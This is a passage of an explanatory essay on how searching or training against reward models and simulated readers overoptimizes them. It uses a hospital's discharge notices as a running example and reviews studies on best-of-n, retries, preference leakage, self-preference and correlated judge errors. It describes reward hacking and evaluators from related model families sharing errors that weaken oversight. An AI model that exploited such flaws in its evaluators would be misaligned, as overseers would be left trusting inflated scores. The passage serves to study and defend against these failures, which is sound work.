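Heavy tails do not seem to be the usual problem with reward models. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked roughly normal. The results for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring strings found none that would let a generator raise its average score with only a small change in its behavior. The tests covered only two fairly small reward models, and the search could not cover every possible string. A simulator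 that predicts a percentage of patients can't have heavy tails in the strict sense, because its scores stop at 100%, but a quirk that let any draft score 100% would do similar damage.

Light-tailed errors can also stop further search from helping if their size depends on the text's quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the simulator scores very good and very bad texts exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on texts within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. A text can score 8 either by being 8 standard deviations above average or by being middling and receiving an error of about 7. The second is far more common, because an error of 7 is only 3.5 standard deviations of the error. Nearly all the highest scores therefore go to middling texts, and the average real response stays below 1 however high the hospital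 sets its threshold.

Combining a filter with a search can make this worse. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study systems that discard texts a safety model rejects and then keep the one with the highest reward score. A hospital would have the same arrangement if it checked drafts for accuracy before giving them to its simulated patient. In their toy example, 39% of candidates are good, 60% are bad and rejected by the filter, and 1% are bad but pass it. The reward score's errors are five times as large on that last group. The average true reward falls from about 0.786 with one candidate to 0.200 with 8,192, where the system picks a bad text 99.96% of the time. The true reward doesn't fall this way when the system picks at random from the texts that pass the filter, so the ranking causes the decline.

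Wachi and colleagues found a milder version with real language models. They drew 256 responses to each of 714 harmful or adversarial requests, filtered them with Llama Guard and ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 256, the share of unsafe selections rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With the same responses and filter but a different reward model, Skywork, the share instead fell to 6.8%. Another model judged which responses were unsafe, so the exact rates are uncertain. But because changing the reward model reversed the trend, a team cannot work out a safe number of drafts from the filter's accuracy alone, or assume that a number that is safe with one simulator is safe with another.

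Search can fail in a third way, by reaching texts unlike those the simulator was trained on. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that the accuracy of best-of-n on grade-school mathematics problems first rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, and attributes the fall to this kind of unfamiliar text.

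Best-of-n is slow to produce unfamiliar text because the generator stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes the distributions of both V and E, so an error the hospital measured on the original drafts may be a poor estimate of the error on drafts it gets after training.

Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as n grows: it can improve steadily, improve and then decline, decline immediately, or decline and then improve. They argue that under fairly general conditions it changes direction at most once. In the quirk example it changes direction twice, because the real response rises with the score, drops where the quirk takes over, and then rises again among the drafts that have the quirk. Seeing the real response improve at two or three search sizes therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep improving at larger ones.

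How often a decline occurs depends on the setting. Karwowski and colleagues varied the true and proxy rewards across small simulated environments, such as grids that an agent has to cross, and found that stronger optimization eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure is specific to their mix of environments, so it is weak evidence of how often the same decline would occur with text.

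### Retrying until a draft passes

Many teams ask for a new draft whenever one fails, rather than ranking several. The chance of releasing a bad text rises with the number of attempts, even though this method looks safer than best-of-n because every draft gets the same test.

Suppose a hospital's generator writes good notices for 98% of patients. The other 2% have complicated prescriptions, and every draft for them is bad. The simulator mistakenly passes each bad draft with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. With one attempt per patient, the hospital releases a bad notice for 2% × 10% = 0.2% of patients. With up to 20 attempts, the chance that the simulator rejects every draft for one of the patients with complicated prescriptions is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The hospital then releases a bad notice for 2% × 88%, or about 1.76% of patients, nearly nine times as many. If every good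 draft passes on the first attempt, the extra attempts raise the overall pass rate from 98.2% to 99.8% only by releasing more bad notices.

Retries are more useful if the simulator also rejects good drafts. Suppose it rejects 30% of them. The second attempt then adds good notices for about 20.6% of patients and bad ones for 0.18%. The sixth adds good notices for 0.17% and bad ones for 0.12%. From the seventh on, each attempt adds more bad notices than good ones. If one bad notice does as much harm as four good ones do good, the hospital should stop after the fifth attempt.

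Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the same effect in programming. Language models wrote solutions to short coding tasks until one passed a standard set of tests, and the researchers then used a much larger set of tests to check whether it was correct. The share of wrong solutions among those that passed rose with the number of attempts. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so the later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where wrong solutions were more likely to pass. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, and with a high enough penalty it was best to make no attempts at all.

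Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models produced more of these false passes. On some tasks, no number of attempts by a weak model would have matched a single attempt by a strong one. The size of the effect varied, and for the Code Llama models the share of false passes rose only gradually. Tests of code are more consistent than simulated readers, so the best number of attempts for a notice could be quite different. But a hospital with many failed drafts may gain more from a better generator than from allowing more retries.

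The 1.76% figure assumes that the simulator's mistakes are independent from one draft to the next. They might instead depend entirely on the patient. The simulator would then pass every draft for one in ten of the difficult patients, perhaps because it overlooks the same missing warning each time, and no drafts for the rest. In that case, retries would leave the rate at 0.2%. In an intermediate case, where the simulator missed 20% of bad drafts for half of these patients and none for the other half, 20 attempts would release bad notices for 0.99% of patients. The simulator misses 10% of bad drafts on average in all three cases, so a hospital can't predict the effect of retries from that average. It also has to score several drafts for each patient to measure how often the mistakes repeat for the same patient.

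The drawback of clustered mistakes is that scoring the notice again will not reveal them. Passing the simulator's complaints to the generator can also raise the miss rate. If the rate rises from 10% on the first draft to 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% on the next four, five attempts release bad notices for 1.70% of patients, compared with 0.82% for five independent attempts at 10%.

### Curves measured in 2022 and 2026

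In 2022, Gao and colleagues published the best-known measurements of how the true score changes with search pressure. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its output the "gold" score and used it to label 100,000 pairs of texts. They then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels and optimized text against these models while tracking the gold score.

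They expressed search pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimization lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α / (2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 drafts. Halving β moves the peak to a divergence of 25, or about 200 billion drafts. Making the simulator more robust can therefore move the peak from a number of drafts that a hospital could exceed to one that it could not afford to generate.

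Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 texts, and it then predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. A larger generator started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a hospital can't find a safe divergence for one method and apply it to the other. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the score being optimized, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

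Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to text outside the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues note that light-tailed, independent errors would not have produced a decline, and suggest that the errors depended on quality. These explanations are compatible, since unfamiliar text may be both worse and harder to score. Neither set of curves shows how people would have responded. The gold score came from a model with the same basic design as the models it was meant to check. Gao and colleagues warn that correlations between reward models could mean their results don't carry over to real settings.

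They also varied the amount of training data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the search may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

When K is smaller than log M, more search helps. Once K exceeds log M, the data are the limiting factor, and further search risks overoptimization. The formula assumes that the true scores are drawn from a normal distribution and that the comparisons can, at best, identify the highest draws, so it contains the same square root of a logarithm as the best-of-n example.

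For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of drafts worth trying grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. In theory, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labeled by a model with 70 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached at any search size. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, while M itself explained 57.1%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the results for this model show that returns diminish sharply but barely distinguish between the two formulas. The square root's advantage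 was clearer for the larger reward models.

This work mostly extends the 2022 curves. It gives teams a reason to collect more data before searching harder, which the earlier curves could not. But its gold score again came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual training of the generator to future work. The formula also doesn't give a number of drafts for a particular hospital, because that depends on how much of the data is relevant to the hospital's notices.

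### Ranking drafts of the same notice

A hospital can learn more from how well its simulator ranks drafts written for the same patient. In the normal case, the expected gain from best-of-n has three factors:

gain = r × spread of V × expected highest of n standard normal draws,

where r is the correlation between the simulator score and the real response among those drafts. In the first example r was 0.71, so the search achieved 71% of the gain that a perfect simulator would have given.

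Teams usually report a correlation across all texts and prompts together (a prompt is one request to the generator, such as one patient's notice). This correlation can be high for reasons that don't help in choosing a draft. For example, notices about one tablet are clearer than notices about nine. A simulator whose scores reflect this difference will correlate with patients' ratings even if its scores don't distinguish between two drafts about the same tablets.

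Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the difference on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with stored reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice, a share Landesberg calls recovery. This method chose the best answer 31.6% of the time.

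Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A simulator that gave all four answers to a prompt their average reference score would therefore have an overall correlation of about 0.90 with the reference scores, but would be useless for choosing between the answers.

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 66.5% of the time. Landesberg illustrates the effect of such ties with four answers worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the choice is random and the expected value is about 0.74.

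Asking the judge which of two answers was better, instead of having it score each one separately, cut the share of ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% when there were only two to choose from. But it did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that compared all four answers with one another and accounted for the compute used.

Landesberg repeated the measurement with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

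| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every row, recovery is close to the correlation within a prompt, as the formula for the normal case predicts. Five judges are too few to establish a general rule, and the reference scores are only a proxy for quality. Still, the match suggests that a hospital can estimate the benefit of a search before running one, by collecting patients' ratings of several drafts of each notice.

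Those drafts should be about as similar as the ones the hospital will choose between. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at ranking the other four. A hospital that tests its simulator on deliberately flawed notices should report those results separately from results on ordinary drafts. Rescaling the scores also raised the overall correlation, by about 23% on average, but left recovery almost unchanged because it preserves the order of the drafts.

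A high overall correlation can be even more misleading when all the drafts come from one generator, as they usually would in a hospital. In a trial with one generator and 24 prompts, Landesberg found an overall correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. The trial is too small to give a reliable estimate, but drafts from one generator will probably be harder to rank than answers from several.

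These correlations can help a hospital decide between searching harder and improving its simulator. Suppose again that the real response varies between drafts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the simulator's correlation is 0.27, the draft it scores highest out of 4 gains about 1.4 points over a random one, and the highest out of 1,000 gains about 4.4. With a correlation of 0.70, the highest out of 16 gains about 6.2. The hospital would therefore do better to improve the simulator and try 16 drafts than to try 1,000 with its current one. The smaller search is also less likely to turn up a rare, very large error.

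## When the writing model and the simulated reader share a model family

In the examples so far, the simulator overrated some of the generator's drafts and underrated others, and its errors averaged zero. That may not hold when the generator and the simulator come from the same model family. If both treat the same confusing phrase as clear, the generator keeps writing it and the simulator overrates nearly every draft.

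In the last section's normal-distribution example, 60% of patients rate an average draft "Very clear", and a draft passes if the simulator predicts at least 70%. If the simulator's errors average zero, about 8% of first drafts pass, and about 67% of patients would rate those drafts "Very clear". If the simulator overrates this generator's drafts by 10 points on average, half of first drafts pass, but only about 63% of patients would rate them "Very clear".

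The hospital in this example has not searched through multiple drafts, so limiting their number would not help. A pass is now much less informative, and staff could easily mistake the higher pass rate for a sign of a good generator.

### How two models come to make the same error

In hospitals, "holding" a medicine means temporarily stopping it. A patient who reads "Hold your metformin until Friday's blood test" might think it means to keep taking the tablets. The writing model and the simulated reader can both miss this possible misreading.

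The most basic thing the two models share is pretraining text. Medical writing uses "hold" in the hospital sense very often, so a generator trained on it is likely to put the word in a notice. A simulator trained on the same writing knows that meaning too, so it correctly answers a quiz question about whether to take the tablets. But the text seldom records what patients at home thought the word meant. Telling the simulator to play a patient may not help much, since personas alone changed almost nothing in the KnowledgeGain experiments.

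Two models can also share writing habits because one was trained on the other's output, even if different companies built them. Developers often fine-tune a small model on text from a larger one because this costs less than paying people to write. If the larger model writes "hold" to mean pausing a medicine, the smaller one learns to write it too. A hospital that then uses the larger model as its simulated patient is testing the smaller model's text on the model that its habits came from.

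Similar post-training can have the same effect. Suppose two developers train their models on the choices of similar raters, or against the same LLM judge, and those raters or that judge favor a reassuring opening line. The writing model then learns to produce such lines, and the simulated reader may learn to rate them highly, whether or not they help patients.

In each case, the simulator's rating adds little evidence, because whatever led the generator to choose the phrase also led the simulator to approve it. The staff may still count the two models' agreement as confirmation.

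Some of this overlap extends to models from different companies. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe trying to train simulators on AI-written replies to Reddit posts. They measured how probable different replies were under Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Replies by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell in the same high-probability range as Qwen's own. Real people's replies were less probable and much more varied, and many just mocked the post.

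They then trained one simulator on 10,000 AI-written replies and another on about 10,000 real ones, rewarding each for replies similar to the originals. The reward rose steadily on the AI-written replies but barely changed on the real ones. A team that used only AI-written replies would have thought its method worked.

Wu and Khatua explain the overlap with the hypothesis that neural networks are converging on a common statistical model of the world. Qwen's training text may also include other models' output, which could explain the overlap too. A predictable sentence can still be clear to people, so the measurement shows how similar the models' writing is, not how often they make the same mistakes.

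### Measuring preference leakage

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how a judge scores a model trained on the judge's own text. They had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model, Mistral 7B, on each teacher's answers. The teachers then judged the students' answers to two standard sets of questions in pairs.

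For any two students, the preference leakage score is

½ × [(W₁ − A₁) / A₁ + (W₂ − A₂) / A₂].

W₁ is the share of comparisons the first student wins when its own teacher judges. A₁ is the average of W₁ and the share it wins when the other student's teacher judges. W₂ and A₂ are the same quantities for the second student. If each student wins 60% of the time with its own teacher and 40% with the other's, both averages are 50% and the score is 20%.

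Li and colleagues used models trained on text written by GPT-4o or Gemini to test how a judge's scores depend on the judge's relation to the model that wrote the training text.

| Relation to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inherited from the judge, same instructions | 19.3% |
| Inherited from the judge, different instructions | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
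| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the inherited case, a Mistral model that had learned from the judge's answers wrote the training text for a new student. If the two students are evenly matched, a score of 23.6% means a student wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and 38% when the other student's teacher is. With a score of 2.8%, those figures are about 51% and 49%.

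An extra generation of copying therefore made little difference, but using judges from an older series nearly removed the effect. The judges from different series were GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the low score could partly reflect weaker judges as well as a more distant relation. The table also covers only one pair of teachers and one small model, which is too little evidence to interpret the order of the two inherited scores.

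The score also depends on how the student learns from the teacher. It was 23.6% after fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers, and −2.7% when the student only saw four of the teacher's answers in its prompt. A hospital that shows its generator a few sample notices written by the simulator's model therefore seems to run much less risk than one that fine-tunes on thousands. When Li and colleagues mixed the teacher's text with other text, the score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no clear threshold below which the mixture was safe.

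For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was close to zero, at −0.1% with Mistral students and 1.7% with students based on a Qwen model. These two judges could still share errors, because the score compares judges only with each other. If both overrate the same phrasing by the same amount, the score is zero however badly they misjudge what people would think.

Asking a simulated reader whether a model from its own family wrote the text is also unreliable. The three judges did no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers. The answers did contain recognizable traces, because a small classifier trained for the task identified the right student 82.4% of the time.

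### Familiar style and shared belief

Self-preference is an LLM judge's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere, often because the style is familiar. It can extend to text by related models. Models can also share errors that don't involve style. If the generator and the simulator both understand "hold" in the hospital sense, both will miss that a reader might not, even if a nurse rewrites the rest of the notice in plain words.

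Rewriting a notice in a neutral style may remove the first problem but not the second. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the students' answers to remove particular features while keeping the meaning. For the students of GPT and Gemini, removing style reduced the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. For the students of Llama and Gemini, the score fell only from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either rewrite. So surface features explain a good part of the leakage, but much of it remained after each rewrite.

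In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) separated style from belief more directly. Five language models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave their reasons. Each model then judged pairs of one right and one wrong answer, including pairs that contained its own. They counted self-preference as harmful when a model chose its own wrong answer over a right one.

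When Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, harmful self-preference fell. But when they then had the judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style, self-preference rose. With the difference in style gone, the judges seemed to choose the answer they agreed with. Mahbub and Feng call this "shared belief", and it is the closest thing in their experiment to a shared error.

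Neither the judge's original belief nor a familiar style always determined its choice. In a further test, the researchers paired the competitor's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong answer with one written by the competitor. The three stronger models then chose the correct answer more often, so a familiar style could outweigh their original belief, but the two weaker models became less accurate.

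If a hospital rewords a notice and its score drops, that is evidence that style contributed to the original score. If the score stays high, the notice might be clear, or the simulated reader might share the writing model's reading of it, and the hospital cannot determine which by rewording the notice further.

### Shared errors across companies

Choosing a simulator from another company avoids the models most closely related to the writing model, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on the public leaderboard Helm, which were compared on 14,042 questions with four options each, this happened about 60% of the time, whereas picking among the three wrong options at random would give a third.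 On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

On the second leaderboard, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often on questions both got wrong, and models with the same basic design agreed about 8 points more often. On Helm, being from the same company added only 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

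Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. Suppose a writer and a judge miss the same 20 questions on a 100-question test. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those, the judge marks 12 wrong answers as correct, compared with about 7 if they chose their wrong answers at random. The judges in the study systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

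Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two very accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so they defined

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each draws one at random from its own probabilities for the options. Chance agreement is the probability that two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. For example, if each model assigns an average probability of 80% to the correct answer among four options, both are right by chance 64% of the time and agree on a wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If observed agreement is 75%, the similarity is (75 − 65.3) / (100 − 65.3),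 or about 0.28. A value of 0 means the models are no more alike than their accuracy implies.

Nine judges then marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

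Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, but they didn't establish why. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a different network design did not seem enough to avoid it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not have continued.

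Both studies count an answer as an error when it differs from the answer key, but a reader simulator should reproduce its readers' mistakes. If a misleading question fools two models and also fools patients, a simulated patient that gets it wrong has predicted correctly. So the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often a generator and a simulated patient will overrate the same notice. The rise with accuracy may matter more, because as models get better at understanding medical text, a generator and a simulator could both become less like a patient who struggles with it, even if they come from different companies.

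### Deserved praise and evidence against a family effect

A simulator may be right to give a high score to text from a related model. The same developer may well make both the best generator and the best simulator, and patients may like that generator's notices most. Mahbub and Feng call self-preference harmless when the judge's own answer is the better one.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separate bias from deserved praise by looking only at criteria that a generator's answers fail to meet and counting how often the judge wrongly marks them as met. Their family measure divides the average rate for generators related to the judge by the average rate for unrelated generators. If a simulator passes 12% of failed notices from related generators and 6% of those from unrelated ones, the ratio is 2. A simulator that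 passes 30% of both has a ratio of 1, which means it is lenient but shows no family bias.

Bias appeared even where a program could check every criterion. On a set of programming problems, most judges were more likely to pass their own failed solutions than those of unrelated models, and results were similar for solutions from models in the judge's family. GPT-5's ratio for its own solutions was about 20, but its verdicts were 97% accurate overall, and when mistakes are that rare, a large ratio can come from a small absolute difference.

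The results were more mixed on HealthBench, a test of medical chat answers. GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, and it rated its own performance about 4 points higher than a group of judges did. Llama 4 Maverick's ratio was 0.71, which means it judged its own answers more harshly. The bias was larger for criteria about communication and about when to send someone for emergency care than for criteria about accuracy. Communication and emergency advice both matter in hospital discharge notices. No human verdicts were available for these answers, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five models as the reference. An error that most of the five shared would count as a correct verdict.

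*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against a family effect. One set of answers came from three models responding to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two of these models came from families that also supplied judges. For each question, the researchers measured how far each judge scored an answer above or below that judge's average for all three. They subtracted the same figure for human ratings, to account for differences in quality, and then the figure for the other judges. The remaining difference between same-family judges and the others was at most 0.035 standard deviations and could easily have been chance.

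The judges' scores also didn't group neatly by family. The three most similar pairs of judges each combined models from different companies. The only pair from one family came fourth, though its similarity of 0.50 was still far above the average of 0.16. The study included only two generator families, so it can't rule out a family effect elsewhere. The preference leakage experiments also examined a closer relation, in which one model learned directly from another's answers.

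However, the same study gives little reason to trust an unrelated simulator. When the judges rated whether the language in answers to everyday questions was acceptable, their scores correlated at 0.36 with one another but only 0.21 with human raters' scores. The human raters' scores also correlated at 0.36 with one another. On whether an answer met checkable requirements, the judges agreed with people (0.42) nearly as well as people agreed with one another (0.47). Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the judges share a standard for subjective qualities that people don't share. Their family test subtracts the other judges' scores, which removes this kind of shared error.

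### Ratings of pseudo-literary nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found a taste that persisted within one series of models. He asked OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 to rate the literary quality of short texts out of 10, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then made the text steadily stranger by adding references to the body, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon.

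The models consistently rated the nonsense higher, even with reasoning turned on. One highly rated version included the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Adding nonsense to an argument could also raise or lower the models' assessment of it. Heilig warned that such effects could pass from one model version to the next when companies use models to judge each other's work.

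Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, told AFP that this was a way to short-circuit a model's judgment, but that it wasn't clear to him that people are so different. His objection is especially relevant to a simulated reader because, if human readers were just as impressed by the nonsense, a simulator that gave it 9 out of 10 would be predicting them accurately. Someone has to ask human readers to rate the same sentences to find out whether the simulator was wrong.

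Some commentators have suggested that OpenAI shaped GPT-5's prose by training it to score well with LLM judges. This is conjecture, because Heilig's tests show what the models rate highly, not how OpenAI trained them to write. Training against LLM judges could produce ornate prose, but so could human raters who liked it or pretraining text that praised it.

Heilig also noticed that after he published a similar experiment, GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment". He suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them, though The Star does not report that the company confirmed this. A hospital that finds phrases its simulator overrates should keep some of them private and write new ones for each test, in case a later version has learned to recognize the published phrases but still overrates similar ones.

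### Crossing generator families with simulator families

A hospital can test for a family effect by having generators from two model families write notices and simulators from the same two families score all of them. It should finalize the notices before any scoring, because if each simulator selected the drafts it scored highest, the comparison would mix differences between simulators with differences between notices.

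The hospital asks each generator for one notice per patient and adds notices its own staff wrote for the same patients. Both simulators score every notice, using the same persona, questions and scale. Real patients then rate the notices without knowing who wrote them. The table shows invented results, as the percentage who rate a notice "Very clear".

| Author of the notices | Real response | Simulator A's score | Simulator B's score |
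|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 60% | 82% | 72% |
| Generator B | 64% | 78% | 80% |
| Hospital staff | 62% | 66% | 65% |

When the generator and the simulator come from the same family, the overstatement is 22 points for A and 16 for B, an average of 19. When they come from different families, it is 12 and 14 points, an average of 13. Pairing models from the same family adds 6 points. If the pass mark is 70%, every AI-written group passes on average with the simulator, even one from a different family, but real patients rate all of the groups below 70%.

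The simulators overrate the staff's notices by only 3.5 points on average, so general leniency is unlikely to explain all of the other 13 points. The remaining 9.5 points could come from errors that the two families share about AI-written text, or from another cause, such as the length of the notices. To find out, the hospital should look at which notices the simulators overrate and ask patients what confused them.

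The 6-point family effect doesn't depend on the patients' ratings. The simulators' average score is 81% for notices from their own model family and 75% for notices from the other generator, which is again a difference of 6 points. The patients' ratings cancel because each generator's notices appear once in each average. The hospital can therefore estimate the family effect cheaply, using hundreds of notices, before it recruits anyone.

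The hospital needs patient ratings for everything else. With 100 patients rating each group of notices, each real percentage has a standard error of about 5 points. That is enough patients to detect the 13-point overstatement between families, but not to show reliably that it exceeds the 3.5-point overstatement for the staff's notices. With 400 patients per group, the 9.5-point difference between the two overstatements would be about three times its standard error. These figures assume independent ratings, so the hospital needs more patients if ratings of the same notice tend to agree.

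Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, so the hospital should repeat the comparison for each patient's set of notices, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for each question. It should check the result both before and after subtracting the other simulators' scores, because the subtraction removes any error they all share. It should also find out what it can about how each model was trained. Two models with different names may be closely related if one was trained on the other's text, and developers often don't disclose this.

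The test measures the generators' ordinary drafts. If the hospital later uses simulator A to choose among many drafts, it should leave the chosen notices unchanged and have both simulators and a new group of patients rate those too. Both simulators may still rate "Hold your metformin until Friday's blood test" as clear even if patients misunderstand it. The family effect for that notice would then be zero, and only the patients' answers would reveal the mistake.

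## Using several simulated readers and interpreting their agreement

Using several simulated readers helps only where their errors cancel out. A hospital with two simulated readers might average their scores for a patient notice, or send the notice only if both pass it. Neither rule catches the problem with "Hold your metformin until Friday's blood test" if both simulated readers take "hold" to mean "stop taking", as a doctor would, when a patient might take it to mean "keep taking".

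Averaging the scores of several simulated readers can cancel out length bias if some favor long answers and others favor short ones. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), four models scored other models' answers. GPT-3.5-turbo tended to score longer answers lower (a correlation of −0.18), and SmolLM2 tended to score them higher (0.23). The average of all four scores was almost uncorrelated with length (0.01). If all four models had favored long answers, the average would have favored them too.

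### How much a panel reduces error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use an effective panel size, which is the number of simulators with independent errors that would match the panel. For J simulators whose errors have the same spread,

effective size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two simulators' errors. Averaging the scores divides the variance of the error by the effective size.

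With five simulators and a ρ of 0.6, the effective size is 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. The standard deviation of the error falls by about 18%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. Adding more simulators would barely help, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

The table applies this to the earlier example in which 60% of patients rate an average draft "Very clear" and the hospital keeps the highest-scoring of 16 drafts.

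| Scores used to choose the draft | Predicted "Very clear" | Real response |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| Average of five, ρ = 0.6 | 71.4% | 66.8% |
| Average of five, independent errors | 69.7% | 68.1% |

The correlated panel takes five times as much computation to run as one simulator and improves real patients' response by about half a percentage point. The text it rates highest typically still passes a 70% mark that real patients' ratings would not meet.

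### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared error

Suppose three simulators predict that 84%, 85% and 86% of patients will rate a notice "Very clear". If 85% of patients would do so, the errors are −1, 0 and +1 points. If only 55% would, the errors are +29, +30 and +31 points. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't use their average, their spread or anything else computed from them alone to tell the two cases apart.

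Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. If the real response to each draft were higher by some amount, and every simulator's error on that draft were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. So without outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise, no statistic computed from the scores can reveal an error that all the simulators share, and their agreement is not evidence against one. The hospital also can't estimate ρ from how closely the scores agree, because good simulators agree when they are right.

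In the first invented example, the simulators agree closely and choose the worse draft.

| Draft | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Average | Real response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold your metformin" | 84% | 86% | 85% | 85% | 55% |
| "Do not take your metformin" | 77% | 79% | 78% | 78% | 75% |

In the second, they disagree widely, but their errors nearly cancel and the average identifies the better draft.

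| Draft | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | Average | Real response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
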